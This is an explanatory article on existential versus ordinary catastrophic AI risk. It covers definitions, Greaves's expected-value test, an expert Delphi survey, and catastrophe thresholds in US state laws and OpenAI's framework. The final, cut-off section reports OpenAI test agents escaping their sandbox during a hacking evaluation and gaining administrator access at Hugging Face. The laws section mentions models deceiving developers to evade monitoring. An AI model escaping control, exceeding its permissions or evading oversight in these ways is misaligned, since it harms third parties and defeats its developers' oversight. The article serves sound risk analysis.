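# Could AI threaten humanity's existence? Existential and ordinary catastrophic risk from AI

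## What makes a catastrophe existential

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, could end humanity or permanently destroy most of the value its future could have had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002), which listed a badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than people) among the ways the world might end, along with nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroid impacts. Researchers have since proposed several different ways AI could lead to such an outcome. A system might pursue goals its developers or users did not intend, a problem called misalignment. A malicious user might use an obedient system to do terrible harm. Companies or states in a race might deploy systems they cannot supervise, or institutions might hand over their decisions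 to AI one at a time until nobody can take them back.

Most disasters along these routes would not be existential, because humanity could recover from them. A disaster from which humanity can recover is an ordinary catastrophe, whatever its size. Even a war that killed billions of people would be one if the survivors could rebuild. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might kill far fewer people and still be existential, because it would be permanent. Extinction is existential for the same reason, but short of extinction, the number of deaths does not determine whether a disaster is existential.

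### The definitions and the people who use them

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he reworded the definition to refer to *premature* extinction or the destruction of humanity's potential for *desirable* future development. "Premature" is needed because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that an extinction that came only when physics allowed nothing further would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions. "Desirable" introduces a value judgement, and much of the later argument is about whose judgement to use.

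In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. Greaves regards his version and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent, because extinction would destroy that potential and so needs no separate mention, and because Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for roughly what Bostrom's longer phrase covers.

An existential catastrophe is an event or process, and an existential risk is the risk that one occurs. There can be a risk even if the catastrophe could never have happened. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which we now know to be physically impossible. Bostrom still counts that explosion as the first human-made existential risk, because the outcome had some probability given what people knew at the time. Estimates of existential risk therefore describe what people have reason to believe,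 and surviving unharmed does not by itself show that an estimate was wrong.

Global catastrophic risk is a looser term than existential risk. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *Global catastrophic risks* (2008), apply it to any risk that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets a rough threshold, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. Surveys, laws and companies do not all use that threshold. Treating existential risk as a subset works well for extinction. It works less well for a future in which people stay healthy and rich but have lost all say over where civilisation goes, because damage to well-being in the everyday sense may be hard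 to find.

A technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) recommended sometimes using the term "extinction risk", because everyone understands it and "existential risk" is jargon. But the plainer term leaves out every catastrophe that people survive.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study existential risks. It has since closed. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry for researchers who work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, also names Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an institution with a generalist focus, not limited to a single hazard. Greaves wrote her paper for another Oxford body, the Global Priorities Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute's report emphasizes wording that outsiders will understand, while Greaves uses decision theory to work out what each wording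 commits its users to.

### Scope against severity

Bostrom reached his definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly each member of the group is affected. People can recover from an endurable harm or cope with it, while a terminal harm either kills them or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance to live the sort of life they aspire to. He treated probability as a third dimension.

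| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom's examples of terminal harm to one person include permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as well as death. The prisoner is probably the closest individual counterpart to a humanity that lives on without any say in its future. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as an endurable global risk, and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. He calls both extremely horrible, but humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan also falls short of being existential, although it could be terminal for the cities it struck.

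By 2008 the widest scope in the grid had become "transgenerational". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) explains that the word covers everyone alive now and every generation that could come to exist. The change made it explicit that most of the loss in an existential catastrophe would fall on future generations.

Bostrom's grid puts genocide in the local row. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that he consigns historical violence on a planetary scale to the lesser class of mere "catastrophe", and that his definition excludes genocide because it strikes one kind of human life and not the whole. Bostrom's paper contains part of an answer, since he classifies genocide as terminal for the people who suffer it and writes that an endurable global risk may still be unacceptable and very serious. But he also wrote that, from the perspective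 of humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters in history are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", which a critic could reasonably read as a ranking of importance. The grid itself only classifies risks. Whether a society should put more effort into preventing genocide or preventing extinction depends on other things, including how probable each is and what anyone can do about it.

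### Three endpoints

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent. His word for this is lock-in: the arrival of a state of affairs, such as a dictatorship, that nobody can reverse any longer. The result might be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form, which he calls an unrecoverable dystopia. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint from October 2026, keep extinction and collapse and put the loss of human influence in the place of dystopia. Their three endpoints are these:

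- Extinction is the death of every human being. A catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of it if anyone survived. Even a population that could no longer have children would not yet be extinct, and an argument that it soon would be needs further premises about biology and the technology still to hand.
- Unrecoverable collapse is the permanent loss of the capacity to sustain or rebuild civilisation, although some people survive. Recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or machines. Nor does sheer length make a collapse unrecoverable: societies might stay poor and disorganised for centuries and still find their way back.
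- Permanent disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future, possibly without mass death. Delegation does not amount to this while people can still challenge decisions, change the objectives and replace the systems.

Dystopia and disempowerment overlap but are not the same. If a human tyrant ruled the world badly and forever, the result would be a dystopia in Ord's sense, but a human would still be in charge. Machines might also run a comfortable world in which nobody's vote had any effect. That world may not be a dystopia by Ord's definition, because he reserves the term for worlds of little or no value. Sienicki and Sienicki want to include such a world if the loss of agency is extensive and permanent enough, and they acknowledge that this requires a judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests they represent. Reasonable people will disagree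 about disempowerment more than about the other two endpoints.

Human extinction is mostly a clear case of existential catastrophe, but Greaves adds a qualification. On her account, the loss of humanity would be so grave because it would be the loss of beings with high intelligence and a high capacity for well-being. If our descendants evolved into a new species, or if some other kind of being with the same qualities replaced us, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She even allows that an AI without feelings might take over, outlast us and then create great numbers of other beings with good lives. Sienicki and Sienicki class human extinction as existential on the assumption that it would end the prospects that matter. This seems a sensible default, because we have no particular reason to expect that a system that had killed everyone would be followed by flourishing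 successors.

The three endpoints do not quite cover every existential catastrophe either. One of Greaves's examples is extreme climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support. In that case, humanity survives, civilisation continues and humans still run it, but the future holds far fewer people than it could have.

### A test with numbers

To be existential, a catastrophe must permanently destroy a large share of the future's value. Permanence alone isn't enough because many permanent losses are small, such as the loss of a dialect when its last speaker dies. Greaves has tried to define this condition precisely.

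Greaves starts with the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this definition, people at the time can never be certain whether they are living through one. For example, a dictatorship that looks permanent may turn out to be short-lived. Even helping somebody across the road could count as an existential catastrophe, because it changes, through a chain of accidents, which people are later born, and one of them might found a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds this a little odd but not fatal to the definition, since nobody could have foreseen the tyranny and it gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads.

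She prefers a definition in terms of expected value, which is the average worth of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability on the available evidence. An event then counts as an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of what humanity's future was expected to be worth. The yardstick for "fraction" is what we would lose if humanity went extinct at once and painlessly. Write E(now) for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value after immediate extinction. Leaving permanence aside for a moment, C is existential if

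E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X))

where α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable. She does not mind the vagueness, because the concept itself is vague in the same way.

Suppose the future is now worth 100 and extinction would reduce that to 0. A terrible war lowers the expected value to 97. The loss of 3 is far below the threshold of 50 for an existential catastrophe, so the war doesn't qualify, however many people it kills. The expected value would fall to 97 if, for example, the war had a 3% chance of ending in extinction and humanity recovered fully in every other case. Such a war would carry a serious existential risk without being an existential catastrophe.

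Now suppose that a world dictatorship has an 80% chance of being permanent, in which case the future is worth 10, and a 20% chance of falling early enough for the future to regain its worth of 100. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28, so the loss is 72. The dictatorship passes the test at α = 0.5 but fails it at α = 0.9.

Whether the dictatorship counts as existential depends heavily on the choice of α. If the chance of permanence is p, the loss is 90 × p. At α = 0.5, the dictatorship counts as existential once p exceeds five ninths, or about 56%. At α = 0.9, it never counts, because the loss must exceed 90 and even certain permanence gives a loss of exactly 90. A worse regime could still count. If its permanent form were worth 5, certain lock-in would mean a loss of 95. Anyone who insists on the stricter threshold is therefore judging, perhaps without realizing it, that a future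 with a tenth of its value left is not lost.

The word "potential" in Bostrom's and Ord's definitions could naturally mean the best future still open to humanity. Greaves tests this reading with a dictatorship that has roughly a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still open, so humanity would have lost no potential, yet the takeover surely ought to count as an existential catastrophe. If a permanent dictatorship is worth 10 and the best future 100, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9, a loss of 89.1. That loss is well above the threshold at α = 0.5 and just below it at α = 0.9. Greaves also rejects reading "potential" as the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible course, because in many of the scenarios that worry people, humanity doesn't follow it. She concludes that the best reading of "potential" is equivalent to expected value.

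The phrase "brings about" also needs care. Learning that an existing dictatorship is permanent makes the outlook much bleaker, but the news is only evidence of a catastrophe that has already happened. Greaves excludes such news by using a technique called counterfactual imaging, which counts what an event would cause and ignores what it would merely reveal.

Greaves uses an admittedly unrealistic case to explain why her definition includes permanence as a separate condition. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value equals that of extinction, even though the future after 2200 is as good as it would have been otherwise. Greaves would add the condition to exclude such cases, because the dangers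 people actually worry about all make the whole of the future worse. Permanence is therefore partly a choice of focus, and a very large temporary horror might be just as bad.

Nobody can measure the expected value of humanity's future, so the test cannot be used to judge any real AI system. It is useful for identifying which factors matter. For a disaster that people survive, these are the probability that its effects are permanent and how good life would be if they were.

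### Contested values

The test depends heavily on how one values futures with different numbers of people, a question in population ethics. On the totalist view, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so premature extinction would be an enormous loss. The implications of a person-affecting view are less clear, because it counts an outcome as bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be deprived of anything. Some philosophers give the relief of suffering such priority over happiness that they may not regard extinction as a loss. Others hold that humans harm animals so much that early human extinction would be an improvement.

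On such views, the inequality gives implausible results. If extinction would be no loss, the right-hand side is zero, and any lasting loss counts as existential, including the loss of the dialect. If extinction would be a gain, the right-hand side is negative, and even an event with no effect on anything counts as existential. Greaves acknowledges that her definitions pick out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. For people who deny that, she proposes using a different benchmark but leaves open what it should be.

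She replies that the dispute undermines the formula more than the concept. People who are untroubled by extinction are still likely to regard a permanent, technologically enabled tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Totalism is also not the only ground for thinking extinction terrible, since some philosophers have argued that it is without appealing to welfare at all. This seems right as far as it goes. It means that the dispute over population ethics matters most for extinction, which most people think of as the plainest example, and much less for a dictatorship with living victims.

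In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise a different objection, that the definitions assume a particular vision of the future. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives this objection some support. It divides existential risks into four classes: "bangs", in which intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly; "crunches", in which human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity", the stage he expected radical new technologies to make possible; "shrieks", in which a posthuman world arrives in a narrow and undesirable form; and "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value. Three of the four definitions refer to posthumanity. A contented farming civilisation that lasted a million years would count as a crunch if something had permanently prevented it from becoming posthuman, and many people would not call that a disaster.

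Greaves gives humanity's prospect of settling other parts of the universe as one reason why its extinction would matter so much. Suppose that 95 of our 100 units of value come from space settlement. An event that confined a happy humanity to Earth forever would destroy those 95 units, making it existential even at α = 0.9. Someone who sees no value in settling space would think the same event destroyed no value.

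Defenders can answer that the later wordings mention neither posthumanity nor space. But Ord's "potential" and Greaves's "value" depend on each user's own view of a good future, so whether a given event is existential can change with the person applying the definition. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition, free of value words, might have advantages. She doubts it. People with different values would either agree on which events count and disagree on how bad those are, or agree on how bad they are and disagree on which events count, and she sees little reason to prefer one to the other. The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that the definitions are neutral. It matters little for the central cases, because human extinction or a permanent cruel regime is a loss on nearly every vision of the future. It matters more for comfortable disempowerment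 and for futures that are modest but happy.

### From a first failure to an existential outcome

Definitions fix the endpoint, and an argument about AI also has to get there. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the steps that such an argument has to cover when the route runs through a disaster:

1. An AI system, or someone's use of one, starts a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
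3. The effects spread on a large scale.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.
6. Survivors fail to preserve or restore what they need.
7. The outcome is existential.

Some steps may happen together, and a permanent endpoint may arrive during the catastrophe instead of after it. Each step needs its own evidence. An experiment in which an AI system behaves dangerously provides evidence about the early steps, but not about whether anyone could stop the spread or rebuild afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki present the scheme as conceptual. They assign no probabilities to the steps and say that many of the scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated. The scheme can help find gaps in an argument, but it provides no evidence that any such argument is sound.

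Gradual disempowerment can also happen without a disaster. People and institutions transfer important decisions to AI systems, and each transfer may be reasonable on its own. But human influence gradually declines, realistic ways of regaining it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent.

The total probability of an existential outcome therefore has two parts. One is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers from it. The other is the probability of reaching a permanent endpoint without such a catastrophe. As an invented example, if the catastrophe has a probability of 10% and humanity would avoid every permanent endpoint in 95% of cases, the first part is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If the second part is 1%, the total is 1.5%, and an estimate that covered only catastrophes would miss two thirds of the risk.

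A failure can follow these routes through three mechanisms. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside the control of those responsible for them. It is existential only if nobody can regain that control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the underlying worry as a gap between what AI systems can do and what developers, governments and institutions can monitor and interrupt. They warn that there is no agreed way to measure either one, and that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate.

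Societal fragility is the degree to which a shock to one part of society spreads to others and causes damage faster than people can repair it. Electricity keeps communications running, communications keep transport and government running, and transport delivers food and medicine. A failure can also prolong itself, as when a breakdown in communications hampers the crews trying to repair it. Spare capacity and alternative suppliers can stop the spread if they do not depend on the same networks as what they replace.

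Institutional collapse can leave a society unable to respond to a catastrophe, even if it still has engineers, equipment and knowledge. It may be unable to get them where people need them because communications are down or nobody has clear authority.

These routes suggest five questions to put to any proposed AI catastrophe.

1. How many people die? This concerns the immediate effects. Only the answer "everyone" settles the matter without the other four questions.
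2. How far does the harm reach? A failure in one company or country may be dreadful for those it touches while the rest of the world stays able to help.
3. How long does it last? The answer depends largely on whether anyone can intervene while the harm is still spreading.
4. Can the survivors recover? Here the evidence has to show more than a long delay. If a society has not recovered by a certain date, that is a fact about the date, and a claim of permanence needs a reason why no realistic way back remains.
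5. Who holds control afterwards? This question comes from the quiet route, and without it a rich and healthy but powerless humanity would look like a success.

The war in the worked example may have killed billions, reached every continent and set the world back by generations, but it is an ordinary catastrophe if survivors can rebuild and still govern themselves. The dictatorship may have taken power with few deaths, but it is existential because of the answers to the last two questions: nobody outside the regime holds any control, and in all likelihood nobody ever will.

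## Where surveys, laws and companies draw the line for a catastrophe

Researchers, legislators and companies have set very different thresholds for how bad an event must be to count as an AI catastrophe. All of these thresholds fall far short of an existential catastrophe, from which humanity could never recover.

The most detailed estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in June 2026. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks would cause between late 2025 and late 2030.

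### How the study worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. The panellists answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. This lets them correct misunderstandings and learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior, but they can still converge on a mistake.

In the first round, in September 2025, the experts gave ratings and reasons. In October and November, they saw the distribution of the previous round's answers and the anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They came from 37 countries, and each had either worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial contributions to research on it.

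The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They include discrimination, fraud, job losses, AI-assisted weapons and misalignment. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. Saeri and colleagues described every level in ten areas of harm, three of which appear here:

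| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No more than slight irregularities |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
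| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Suppose an expert assigns 5, 15, 35, 30 and 15 points to the five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. That expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%. If the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, the average severity is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 5, or 3.35. The published figures are averages of such answers across the experts who rated each risk.

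Everyone did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

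### What the experts estimated

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level within five years. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
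| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the danger that companies or states racing each other will release unsafe systems. Misalignment was not in the top five by average severity, although the experts put its chance of catastrophe at about 17%, or 9% with mitigation.

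Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigation: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The figure for environmental harm is the least reliable because so few experts rated it.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as a high probability that at least one catastrophe will happen. They never asked the experts for that joint probability, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. Adding the percentages would work only if the outcomes excluded one another. Eighteen risks at 10% each would sum to an impossible 180%. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But a single disaster might involve a hurried release, a model with dangerous capabilities and a criminal who used it for a cyberattack, and it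 would then count under three headings. If every catastrophe were the same event, the chance of at least one would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The published numbers are therefore compatible with any probability from 21.5% to near certainty.

The individual figures also need caution, because an average of 20% could mean that every expert chose 20%, or that a quarter chose 65% and the rest chose 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about this end of the scale. On misalignment, for example, some thought that current AI systems could not have goals of their own, while others expected a rapid catastrophe if the problem did arise.

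The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some members nominated themselves, and people who specialise in a danger tend to give extreme outcomes a higher probability than forecasters with a proven record. Even with mitigation, the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. These included exposure to toxic content, though one expert on that topic wrote that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe alone within five years. The panel may have given such different risks at least 5% partly because members were reluctant to give any outcome a probability close to zero.

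Saeri and colleagues say their figures agree with estimates from forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This is a loose check, because 2% and 20% would count as agreement, and the question they cite from the forecasting site Metaculus uses a different threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a million deaths would mean losing about one person in 8,200. The COVID-19 pandemic killed several times that many, and humanity recovered. Forecasting tournaments have used a threshold of 800 million deaths, which would still leave about nine tenths of humanity alive. Saeri and colleagues report that the resulting estimates of the probability of such a disaster by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%.

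The financial threshold is lower still. To compare money with deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US federal agencies use roughly that value or somewhat higher. At $10 million per death, the study's financial threshold of $100 billion corresponds to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of its threshold of a million deaths. The exact value hardly matters here, because the two thresholds would match only if a life were worth $100,000.

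For many risks, then, the financial threshold is probably easier to cross. The study did not require the harm to come from a single event, so an expert could reasonably add up losses over the five years, and $20 billion a year would be enough. One expert on discrimination by AI systems wrote that its cost would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year even with mitigation, but was thinking of deaths in the hundreds, far fewer than a million.

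Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after pilot testing because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. The scale describes the catastrophic level of financial loss as "economic collapse to global economic collapse", but the world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year and could absorb a loss of $100 billion. Experts who relied on the description may have had something much worse in mind than those who relied on the dollar figure.

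The catastrophic level has no upper limit, so it includes existential catastrophes such as human extinction or an authoritarian regime that nobody could ever remove. But the experts gave a single probability for the whole level. The 18% for power centralization therefore covers both a permanent world dictatorship and a financial loss that humanity could repair in a few years. Saeri and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of one million.

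These figures can at most set an upper limit on the probability of an existential outcome. If the experts were consistent, the chance that dangerous capabilities cause human extinction by late 2030 is at most 21.5% and could be almost zero. This limit applies to only five years, so it doesn't cover a slower process that becomes irreversible in 2040.

A risk can warrant action without being existential. Saeri and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks, including US guidelines for dams. The estimates are a good reason to take precautions against large disasters, but they shouldn't be quoted as the probability that AI will destroy humanity.

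### Thresholds in law and at OpenAI

US state legislatures have chosen much lower thresholds. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

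Companies also set thresholds. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) to decide which capabilities need special safeguards. The framework calls the outcomes it is meant to prevent "severe harm."

| Source | People | Money | Does intangible harm count by itself? | Money threshold per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion in losses | Yes, on the scale of civilisation | $100,000 |
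| California, SB 53 | Over 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss in one incident | No | $20 million |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Over 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss in one incident, excluding lost share value | No | $20 million |
| OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars |

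The last column divides the money threshold by the number of people. At $10 million a life, $1 billion corresponds to 100 deaths, so the financial and casualty thresholds in the state laws are roughly equivalent. OpenAI's financial threshold is harder to reach than its casualty threshold, because $200 billion corresponds to 20,000 deaths and a few thousand casualties would be enough. In the Delphi study, the financial threshold is by far the easier one to reach. The same disaster can therefore be a catastrophe under one definition and not under another. For example, a cyberattack that killed nobody but destroyed $2 billion of property would meet the state threshold but fall well short of the other two.

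The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), as SB 53 is formally known, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to such harm. New York's wording is almost the same. In the text from the New York State Legislature, the harm must also arise in one of three ways:

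- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's law counts serious injuries the same as deaths. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* summarises the threshold as more than fifty deaths, but an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would also meet it. The number was a political choice. An earlier draft analysed by a California State Assembly committee set the threshold at 100 people, twice the number in the final law.

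OpenAI's definition has changed too. In its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company said "catastrophic risk" included existential risk but was not limited to it. The 2025 version's footnote on severe harm lists only casualties and economic damage, though permanence appears elsewhere in the document. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability must meet five criteria before the company treats it as relevant, and one is that the danger be immediate or irreversible. A harm that people could later repair can therefore still qualify if it is immediate.

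OpenAI tests what a model can do rather than waiting for casualties. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity after concluding that the model, if suitably equipped, could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that a revision was under way, so these rules may soon change. OpenAI was still using the "Critical" rating in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

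Most large companies do not build frontier models and have no comparable threshold. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a companion to the Delphi study, compared the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with the severity that the experts assigned to them, and found no clear relationship. For the scenario with mitigations, the rank correlation was −0.26, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The 95% interval runs from −0.65 to 0.20, which is consistent with a weak positive relationship but not a strong one. This suggests that companies are not choosing which risks to disclose by how severe the experts think they are.

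### Why a regulator might choose a low line

A regulator can observe 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, because coroners and hospitals can count the victims, insurers can value the property, and a court can decide whether a model contributed. Nobody could assess an existential catastrophe this way, since an extinction would leave no one to do it, and people might argue for decades about whether an authoritarian takeover was permanent.

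These laws can be enforced before anyone dies, because the threshold for a catastrophe mainly determines which risks developers must assess and report on. Under New York's act, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one if a large developer fails to publish or follow its safety framework, makes a false statement about its risks, or fails to report an incident. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies fall under California's law, few enough for a state to supervise.

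Both states also require reports of events well below the catastrophic line. In New York, a developer will have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, including a loss of control that injures one person. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if it hurts nobody, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days, according to a State Assembly analysis. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues that governments need such disclosures to track and respond to the risks. This seems right, and it also applies to existential risks. An AI system that could kill everyone could presumably kill more than 50 people, so a developer who looks carefully for the smaller danger has some chance of finding the larger one.

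The drawback of a low threshold is that an accident with 51 casualties and the extinction of humanity both count as catastrophic. A developer could satisfy the law by concentrating on such accidents, which are more likely and more familiar. OpenAI gives a similar reason for its higher threshold, saying that it wants the most severe risks to receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude".

A threshold based on casualties and property damage also ignores whether the harm is permanent. It includes a billion dollars of damage that a city repairs in two years, but not a permanent loss of political freedom that involves no casualties or property damage. Lowering the numbers would not help, because a takeover that caused neither would still fall below the threshold. The laws would cover such a takeover only if it also risked the physical or financial harm they list.

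The single-incident requirement excludes harm that accumulates. If AI systems made a million separate decisions that each cost somebody $5,000, the total would be $5 billion, but no one incident would come near the threshold. New York also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so its definition would not cover a government that used AI to entrench itself by legal means. These limits are understandable in a state law about a handful of developers, but they mean that a company could truthfully report that it had found no catastrophic risk while its systems were helping to bring about a future that people could never reverse.

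The Delphi study is better in this respect because its experts could count lost rights and democratic collapse even without any deaths. But they could not give a separate probability for a permanent loss. A survey could fix this fairly easily by also asking, for every catastrophe, how likely it is that humanity never recovers.

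## A loss of control that was contained: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a copy of an AI model that carries out a task by itself. These agents did so by running commands on a computer. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems. Nine days after they first got in, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible.

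The attack killed nobody, so it falls far below the casualty thresholds in the state laws and in OpenAI's framework. It is relevant to existential risk because many of the scenarios begin with AI systems escaping their developer's control, which happened here and was recorded in detail. OpenAI published its incident report on August 26, 2026. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and could remove confidential details from their text.

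### How the attack came about

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to see the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

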